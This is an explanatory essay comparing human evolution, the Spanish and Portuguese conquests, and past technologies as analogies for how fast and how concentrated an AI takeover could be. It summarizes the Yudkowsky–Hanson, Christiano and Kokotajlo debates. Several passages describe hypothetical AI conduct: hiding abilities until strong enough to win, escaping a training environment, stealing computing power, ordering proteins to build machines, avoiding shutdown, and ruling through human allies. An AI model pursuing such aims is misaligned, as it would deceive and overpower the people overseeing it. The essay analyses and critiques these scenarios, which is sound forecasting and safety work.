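# Human evolution, the conquistadors and past technologies as analogies for advanced AI

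## What the three analogies are and what they are used to predict

People who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from an earlier period in which power shifted or a new technology changed how people lived. They use it to predict how quickly control of the world could shift if AI becomes much more capable, and how concentrated that control would become. Most choose one of three precedents: the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors, the small Spanish and Portuguese forces that overthrew or dominated large states in the sixteenth century, and the spread of ordinary technologies such as electricity. Their predictions differ a great deal.

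### The three precedents

The evolution analogy is the argument that AI may repeat the leap by which humans came to dominate other species. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, yet humans went on to build spaceships and nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's history of the dispute, paraphrases the worry that AI developers might likewise make their systems bigger many times with modest results, then do it once more and get something able to conquer the world.

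Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, is the main source of the conquest analogy. He argues that a small force with a modest advantage can take over far larger societies, as the conquistadors did. He kept meeting forecasters who assumed that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. In response, he cited the expeditions of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, whose technology and cunning he judged "better but not that much better" than their opponents'. He concluded only that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

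The technology analogy is the argument that AI will spread and distribute power as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the best-known recent version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two Princeton computer scientists count even electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The argument has spread well beyond computer science. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question underlying current disputes about AI.

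Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expect a faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, over years rather than decades. Both reason from economic history and expect many parties to take part in the change.

### Takeoff and related terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a slow one, in which progress accelerates continuously across a large firm or the wider economy. He counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and as fast if the one-year doubling (or an equal jump in ability) comes first.

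World output now doubles about every 25 years, so it grows a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean several years of growth at nearly seven times the present rate.

The word "slow" is misleading here, because Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones exist, so on his view a slow takeoff brings large changes sooner. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", because readers will otherwise take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is far off. In Tom Davidson's model, even a gradual takeoff is quick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about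 three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

A discontinuity is progress far above what one would expect from the earlier trend. Progress can be very fast without being a discontinuity if it has been accelerating for years and continues to do so.

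Takeover means that an AI, or a small group using AI, gains control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a level of advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that the holder of a DSA might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

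### Ability, control and the sharing of power

People debating AI often conflate how fast its abilities grow, how fast control shifts, and how widely power is shared at the end. A forecast about one of these does not necessarily settle the others.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate "capabilities takeoff speed", the pace at which AI improves around the human level, from "impact takeoff speed", the pace at which its effect on the world increases. Either can be fast while the other is slow. In an illustration from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, although the growth rate is the same.

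AI's abilities could also improve quickly while the economy hardly changes. Yudkowsky has suggested, apparently seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because the car, unlike the catastrophe, needs government approval. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it is strong enough to win. In either case, world output, which Christiano uses as his measure, would give little warning.

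Control could shift suddenly even if AI ability had grown gradually. Kokotajlo imagines a world well into a slow takeoff, where people mostly keep the many lesser AI systems under control, but one somewhat better system might still take over.

Takeoff speed seems to matter most for how power is shared. If takeoff is slow, the usual reasoning goes, many firms and governments will have capable AI at the same time, and ordinary political and economic competition will decide the outcome. If it is fast, whoever has the first such AI may control everything. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain that kind of control even in a slow takeoff. He granted Christiano's picture of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country thirty years ahead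 of everyone else could have conquered them all. No country got that far ahead, because inventions leaked across borders. But if progress were ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months, and a company might keep its discoveries secret for that long. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more.

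Some months later, Kokotajlo realized that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everybody innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay one year ahead. He compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If the leading project makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, that is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that when many parties share in a takeoff, this effect automatically makes it harder for any one of them to pull away from the others. He still thought that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff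 lasting several years would probably have enough to do so. Christiano accepted that a major nation could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could.

### How the dispute began

The argument took its present shape in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

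Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about how likely a single AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually comes to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team first showed the public the mouse in 1968. Engelbart understood early how computers could help people build better computer tools, but he lost most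 of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because an AI could rewrite the mind that was doing the improving.

This stemmed from a disagreement about method. An outside view is a forecast from similar past cases, called its reference class, while an inside view is a forecast from a model of how the case at hand works. Hanson favoured the outside view, and his reference class was the few times growth had suddenly sped up, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. He projected from those cases another transition, lasting a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month.

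Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems that closely resemble earlier ones, where people tend to plan too optimistically. He thought an exact inside view would work for a moon rocket, whose parts engineers can predict precisely. He thought AI fit neither case. He argued that when the underlying causes change, forecasters can only imagine how the new causes would operate and draw loose conclusions, a method he called the "weak inside view". His example was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so he saw no reason for it to keep its pace once minds running a million times faster took over the engineering. He saw two precedents of the right size, the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Hanson asked why anyone should accept that list.

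Toward the end, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI that grows from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first of those years, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but far from unheard-of.

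Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about whether others could copy the leader than about the number of weeks. Hanson observed that the earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller edge. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking to others. Chimpanzees could not copy the brains of early humans, but people can imitate one another. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that AIs might trade improvements among themselves, but that a human could not install a better cortex.

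Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be copies of scanned human brains, and his version of gradualism became less persuasive as machine learning advanced faster than brain scanning. Christiano took up the gradualist side. His 2018 argument rests on two premises: a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2021, partly in a live chat, and ended up discussing the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Christiano admitted was awkward for him.

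### The predictions side by side

The table describes each analogy the way the people who rely on it use it. The range of times for the evolution analogy depends largely on when one starts counting.

| Analogy | Speed | Concentration of power | Advantage needed for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | A few hours to a few years | One AI, or the project that builds it | Very large, though a small change in design might produce it |
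| Conquest | A few years, even if AI's ability grows gradually | A small force comes to rule far larger societies, with the help of local allies | Modest: somewhat better technology and strategy |
| Technology | Decades for Narayanan and Kapoor; years for Hanson and Christiano | Many firms and states, with more weight for the largest | Very large: more than the rest of the world combined, in the version Kokotajlo set out to rebut |

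## The case from human evolution

The evolution analogy rests on the similarity between humans and chimpanzees. The two species' brains have the same main parts, yet humans control the planet, including where chimpanzees can live. People who use the analogy conclude that a modest gain in intelligence can bring an enormous gain in power.

### Close relatives with very different fates

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), part of his debate with Hanson, presents the comparison as a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have seen everything in the universe so far except an intelligent creature. They argue about what the newly arrived hominids (humans and their extinct close relatives) might do with language. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection can. The Skeptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds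 of millions of years without doing so, and that a stone handaxe hardly compares with a dividing cell.

The Skeptic then argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with hominids, so if hominids can trade ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 percent as good at it. The Believer offers several possible answers but is sure of none. Learning might compound during childhood. A brain might become powerful enough to control itself. Or thinking might have a critical threshold, so that a single missing component makes a very large difference in ability. Yudkowsky wrote with hindsight, so the Believer was bound to win. As one reader commented under the post, the dialogue shows that a radical change is possible, but not that it is probable.

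The analogy also requires that the human brain is not a new kind of brain. Human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of small changes. Yudkowsky (2013) noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that someone who had never seen an intelligent species might expect one that conquered its planet to have a complex new organ.

He attributed this to how slowly genes spread. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a gene with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. Many genes can spread at the same time, but a gene that helps only in combination with another can spread only once the other is common. Only a few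 hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, which leaves time for a few hundred such steps in a row.

Neuron counts support the idea that the brain's basic design stayed the same. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared the number of neurons in the brains of different mammals. In primates, the number rises almost in proportion to the brain's size. By that pattern, a primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, as a human brain does, would have about 93 billion neurons, which is close to the human count of about 86 billion.

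People who accept all this can still disagree about what made the difference. Herculano-Houzel emphasizes the number of neurons. Yudkowsky thinks the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that they lie in how the brain processes information. He argued that if evolution could have made a human simply by enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold, it would have done so much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If the number of neurons made the difference, AI developers might set off a leap just by building a bigger system, whereas if algorithms did, they would need a new idea, though perhaps only a small one.

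The best-known account of how human evolution turned out for other apes is the "gorilla problem" described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he says that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

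Some critics object that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to rank machines above humans. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, but this has not protected them from humans. An AI would only have to be better than humans at whatever matters for gaining control.

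Russell's version assumes less than Yudkowsky's. The gorilla problem is about what happens to the less intelligent party once there is a large gap in intelligence, and it would be just as serious if the gap took a century to open. Yudkowsky also needs to argue that the gap could open quickly.

### Returns on better brains

Yudkowsky's argument starts from an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement each improvement would make possible. He used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show why the exact amount matters.

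In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

When k is below one, a mind's efforts to improve itself die out. A k slightly above one gives steady growth, like that of the world economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. A k far above one gives an explosion, especially if the AI can improve its software without waiting for new chip factories.

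Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about which of these is right. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, progress should have slowed. He counted about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus*, and then 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He admitted these markers were arbitrary, since nobody can say that the two intervals brought equal gains. But he thought stone tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes all suggested progress at a steady or moderately increasing rate.

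Yudkowsky found a second clue in the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent, and extra thinking were of little use, evolution would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky compared this to the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on lighting in total after lamps become more efficient. He concluded that better algorithms had made larger brains more worthwhile.

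He also argued that diminishing returns would have produced close competitors. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has poisons so much better than the others' that it has taken over. If intelligence worked the same way, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simple language while hominids struggled toward full grammar.

This evidence does not establish that returns on intelligence keep growing. Natural selection probably acted more strongly on intelligence as hominids competed more with their brains and less with their bodies, and Yudkowsky accepted that this alone might explain why progress seemed to accelerate. His firmer claim was that returns did not fall much. Even that may not hold for the most recent period, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and he thought it plausible that the benefits of a bigger brain had leveled off.

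Another worry is that humans could be a fluke. Nobody is around to notice on planets where intelligence never evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is weak evidence about how hard it was. Yudkowsky answers with a result about lucky survivors. If many lockpickers have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes longer than that, the few who succeed will spend about the same time on each lock on average, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread widely across Earth's history. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to contain such a step. One might well lie further back, between spiders and lizards for example.

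The argument from human evolution to AI depends on what drives improvement in each. Natural selection put fairly steady pressure on hominid brains, and hominids could not use their growing intelligence to redesign their own neurons. An AI that works on its own design can apply more intelligence to that work as it improves. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stall early or to improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of conditions in between that would produce slow, steady improvement.

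He also said that if human engineers needed eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be "astonished" if they then needed another ninety to reach the level of modern humans. Nearly all of the brain's machinery was in place before the last step, so he compared human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake.

### Neurons and computing power

A rough comparison of neuron counts shows why the analogy with human evolution worries people who watch AI systems grow. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the usual estimate of 28 billion for chimpanzees, and that difference took around five million years to evolve. The chimpanzee estimate fits Herculano-Houzel's rule for primates, which gives 21 to 29 billion neurons for a brain between a quarter and a third the size of a human one. The difference is similar in the cortex alone, where Neuroscience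 News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports 16 billion neurons in humans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

AI developers can triple the computation used to train a model much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it triples in about eight months (ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years). Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year, so tripling could take from seven to ten months.

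The example assumes that computing power corresponds to brain size, which is doubtful. Training compute is all the calculation used to make a model, including processing the data it learns from. The nearest equivalent of a larger brain is probably a larger network. If developers divide extra compute equally between a larger network and more data, they need nine times the compute to make the network three times larger. At the present rate of growth in compute, that takes about 16 months, which is still extremely fast compared with evolution.

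Yudkowsky would not rely on this calculation. In 2013 he called it "entirely pointless" to use the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive, because better algorithms keep changing how much a given amount of hardware can do. But he allowed that someone might push k above one by running a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much hardware, much as adding uranium bricks eventually starts a reactor.

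Neuron counts are also an unreliable guide to power, because the neurons' location and function evidently matter a great deal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times as many as in a human (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). All but about 6 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

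A threefold increase in neurons or computing power does not usually lead to world domination. Herculano-Houzel estimates that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas, yet gorillas did not come to dominate the world. The compute used to train AI has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is more than eight threefold increases in a row, and no AI has taken over the world. Someone who believes in the evolution analogy can fairly reply that the earlier increase in neurons gave baboons and gorillas no warning of human dominance, but this means the analogy cannot be used to predict which increase to worry about.

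### What the analogy predicts

If the analogy holds, an AI's ability could jump once it passes some threshold, even though its developers had changed little about it. Herculano-Houzel thought that because neurons work in combination, intelligence might rise faster than the number of neurons, and might jump when the brain reaches a critical point.

The analogy also suggests that the more capable party can start without wealth, weapons or territory. In *Surprised by Brains*, the Skeptic asks how brains could ever build complex machines without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The Believer can say only that "they'll think of a way". This answer turned out to be correct, although it sounds evasive.

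Yudkowsky offered a more specific route for AI. An AI that could predict how proteins fold might email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build tiny machines that build better ones. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the folding problem in 2020, but it was a specialized program that could not carry out such a plan. Predicting how proteins fold was therefore not enough by itself, though Yudkowsky had imagined a much more general AI doing it.

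Yudkowsky thought that even a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective thinking as humanity applies to a problem, because most people are not scientists, and scientists duplicate one another's work and can share ideas only by talking and writing. An AI would have to wait about two years for a new gigawatt data center at the pace Epoch AI reports, so he expected it to improve its software first and to rent or steal existing computers.

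However, early humans had one great advantage over such an AI, because no chimpanzee had built them, was watching them, or could switch them off. This makes the claim about resources the weakest part of the analogy, since an AI may have to gain the freedom that humans had from the start.

Russell said in a September 2026 interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that the losing side might never understand how it lost. Chimpanzees could not explain how humans might make them extinct, he said, because they cannot comprehend things like nuclear weapons. He added that an AI planning a catastrophe would have good reason to make it irreversible, since a smaller one might lead governments to shut the AI industry down. If he is right, there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to warn people.

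Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also use chimpanzees and Aztecs as examples in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Aztecs had the same kind of brain as the Spanish but had never seen a gun or a warhorse, and this difference in knowledge was enough to make the Spaniards' weapons a surprise. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose", Yudkowsky and Soares call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

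This reasoning is hard to test because someone could use it to predict almost anything of a sufficiently intelligent opponent. If humans cannot foresee how a superior intelligence would win, then being unable to describe its attack does not show that they are safe. But it is not evidence of danger either, so the case for danger has to come from the earlier premises.

The analogy's implications for the concentration of power depend on Hanson's old question of whether improvements spread. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, AI projects can no more use one another's improvements than chimpanzees could acquire hominid genes. One project is seven days ahead when its AI starts to improve itself, and that lead is eventually enough for the AI to shut down or restrict every rival. In his opposite scenario, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements freely, and none gets far ahead.

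### Two different speeds

The leap to humans took about five million years, which is very quick on an evolutionary timescale and very slow on a human one. It is less than 1 percent of the roughly 550 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of the seventy years since AI research began would be about eight months. But five million years is also about a thousand times as long as recorded history, so a human observer would have had plenty of time to notice what was happening.

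People who expect a fast takeoff compare the time evolution took to get from a chimpanzee-like brain to a human one with the time it took to produce a chimpanzee-like brain, and conclude that the last stretch is short. This comparison cannot be converted into days or years for AI without deciding whether a generation corresponds to a training run, a new model, or a change that an AI makes to its own code. Yudkowsky did not choose among these, and wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

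The choice also affects which event counts as the leap. Humans had brains like today's long before they had farms or cities, and most of their power over other species came later, through culture. The takeover lasted millions of years if it began with the first enlarged brains, but only about ten thousand if it began with the first farms.

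## The case from the conquistadors

Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in about two years, and everyone involved was human, so the conquest analogy doesn't depend on an evolutionary timescale or on a gap in intelligence as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. Kokotajlo (2020) used the analogy in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to dispute the assumption that a takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined. He warned that he was not a historian, and that his cases might suggest something about AI but could not prove anything.

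### How strong a would-be ruler has to be

The view he opposed holds that a party can take over only if it starts out strong, as China or the United States would, or grows much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI would probably start in a laboratory with very little money. If many companies and countries make progress at about the same time, as Christiano expects, no single AI will outgrow the rest, so a takeover seems to require godlike abilities.

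Kokotajlo later reviewed his own essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, which had copied the essay from the research group AI Impacts. He opposed what he called "The China Argument", which holds that an AI would have to outclass the most capable person by an enormous margin to take over the world, because China is far more capable than any individual and still cannot do it. He thought this mattered for a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who gave a takeover only a 40 percent chance even if an AI had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

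### The three expeditions

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Kokotajlo says Cortés destroyed his ships so that nobody could retreat. On the way to the empire's capital, Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000, Cortés fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily. Cortés took the emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace and ruled the city through him.

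Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice its size landed to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, beat the new arrivals and took the survivors into his army. By July 1520 Tenochtitlán was in revolt. In Kokotajlo's telling, the Spaniards murdered the emperor and fought their way out overnight with heavy losses. They took refuge in the city of Tlaxcala and raised a wider uprising from there, while smallpox killed many people on every side. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. They defeated an Aztec force of between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors with 400 boats.

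Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro claimed to come in peace with gifts and useful information, so the emperor, who had just defeated his brother, let him approach. Pizarro ambushed the emperor at their meeting, killed his retinue and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave the Incas orders through him. Then he killed the emperor and allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to recover the city. Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

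Afonso de Albuquerque faced better-armed opponents. In 1506, eight years after Europeans first sailed around Africa into the Indian Ocean, he helped the king of Portugal, a tiny state, plan to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade, which was most of the world's trade. Kokotajlo says that Afonso completed the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he wanted only ports rather than whole empires. But he had no plague or civil war to help him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

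Several readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. Afonso matters to the argument because he was the one conqueror who succeeded without an epidemic, though he also conquered the least territory. Kokotajlo responded to the objection by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three history books.

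Kokotajlo responds to the suspicion that he chose his cases to fit his argument by saying that he had never heard of Afonso until the morning he started writing. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, guessed that something similar had happened elsewhere at about the same time, and found Afonso after some 20 minutes of searching. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, so other conquistadors had no comparable empires to fail against. His correct guess is some evidence for his argument, but he was looking for another success, so he could not learn from his search how many expeditions had failed.

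### Technology and experience

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won partly because of their technology. Steel armor, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but men in armor still died in battle, and gunpowder was scarce. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo added that the Spaniards fought mostly with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload. Many of them swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

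To show that equipment was not enough, he asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He also does not think the conquistadors were all exceptional commanders, because one small region was unlikely to produce so many at once.

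His "non-expert guess" is that the conquistadors had more experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. They knew how to find allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. The people they attacked had no such experience and often misjudged them. The Incas, for instance, did not expect Pizarro to kidnap their emperor.

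The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with steel swords would still have had their city's old enemies, whereas Cortés had no part in local feuds when he arrived. Being an outsider may have helped him as much as any diplomatic skill. Kokotajlo says that if he is wrong about the conquistadors' skill, his conclusion becomes stronger, because an even smaller advantage was enough. That follows only if nothing else explains the victories. If the conquistadors also needed luck or disease to win, an AI with the same small advantage and ordinary luck would probably lose.

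### Four things an AI might do without

Kokotajlo draws four lessons, each about something a conqueror can apparently do without. One of these things is resources. Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but neither country committed anywhere near its full strength, and Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlán had. Kokotajlo describes the conquests as non-state groups conquering states, although he acknowledges that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed their claim to represent a powerful king to be listened to.

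A conqueror also doesn't need an overwhelming advantage, so the argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that builds tiny self-copying machines. Kokotajlo thinks that better software might be enough, particularly for analyzing intelligence and persuading people. The AI would need to be only about as cunning relative to its opponents as Cortés was relative to his. It would have no experience of conquest, but he suggests that being smarter might make up for that.

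A conqueror who learns quickly also doesn't need to know much about the target beforehand. Cortés had heard rumors of a rich empire but knew little about its weapons or tactics. An AI might likewise know little at first except that it was in a training environment, and learn the rest after escaping.

The lesson that most surprised Kokotajlo was that conquerors can win while fighting one another. Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow Spaniards while conquering Peru. Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival, and eventually lost his position because of intrigues at home. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to play the Europeans off against each other. He thinks the Europeans' diplomatic skill explains part of this, but attributes it "mostly" to other things, and supposes that they were united in the ways that mattered.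 That leaves much unexplained, and without knowing what held the conquistadors together, it is hard to say whether the same thing would hold quarreling AIs together.

### Conquest as a way of winning obedience

In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo proposed a general model of such conquests, in which military takeover is a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a conqueror has to become a better "Schelling point" than rival claimants. (A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to make it.) Winning battles helps, but the conqueror does not have to beat every rival at once. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals change sides without a fight.

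If each success doubles a coalition, the coalition grows like compound interest. A force that starts with 500 people has 500 × 2ⁿ after n successes, or 128,000 after eight. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés's final army had between 81,000 and 201,000 people. Reaching that size from 500 people in 25 months takes 7.3 to 8.7 doublings, or roughly one every three months, although the real growth was much less even.

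On this model, a conqueror's initial strength matters less than whether each success gains more support than it loses. In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that from a list of the conquistadors' assets alone, he would have guessed they could beat a force ten times their size. In fact they beat empires about ten thousand times their size. A commenter replied that it was wrong to multiply the conquerors' strength by some number, and that an epidemic was a better comparison. Once an advantage passes a threshold, how far it spreads may depend mainly on how many people there are to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed. The threshold resembles the one in Yudkowsky's reactor example.

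Starting from 500 people, a coalition would need 24 doublings to include everyone alive today. At Cortés's average pace, that would take about six years. Real empires have not grown like this. Another commenter estimated that large premodern empires topped out at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Slow communication and language barriers make a large empire harder to hold together, though both would probably be smaller problems for an AI than for the Mongols.

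Steady doubling also makes success look more certain than it was. If a conqueror has an 80 percent chance of winning at each step, and a single defeat ends the campaign, the chance of eight wins in a row is 17 percent. With a 95 percent chance at each step, it is 66 percent. Cortés recovered from his worst defeat, so a defeat does not always end a campaign. But an AI might not get a second chance if its developers caught it and shut it down.

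A further difficulty is that doubling accounts for the size of the coalition but not for how the small Spanish minority ended up ruling its allies. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put native allies at 98 percent of Cortés's army, and his figures for the final assault imply about 99 percent. He originally wrote that the Spanish gained control by breaking their treaties, but in the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts essay he added that he was no longer sure this was true. An AI with human allies would also have to gain control of a coalition in which it was a small minority.

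### A takeover with human help

If AI follows this pattern, one party could gain control within a few years. Cortés took about two years, and Afonso took seven by Kokotajlo's dates. Pizarro captured the emperor almost at once, but the Spanish then took forty years to gain full control of Peru, so a long struggle might follow the decisive moment.

Kokotajlo imagines that the conflict might be between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, rather than between humans and robots. In his scenario, the side with advisers wins, and the advisers become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down rebellions by everyone else. The evolution analogy doesn't explain how an AI without money, weapons or territory could get started, but here its human allies would already have them. Even if an AI had no aims of its own, a small group of people with a better AI than anyone else's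 could gain power the same way.

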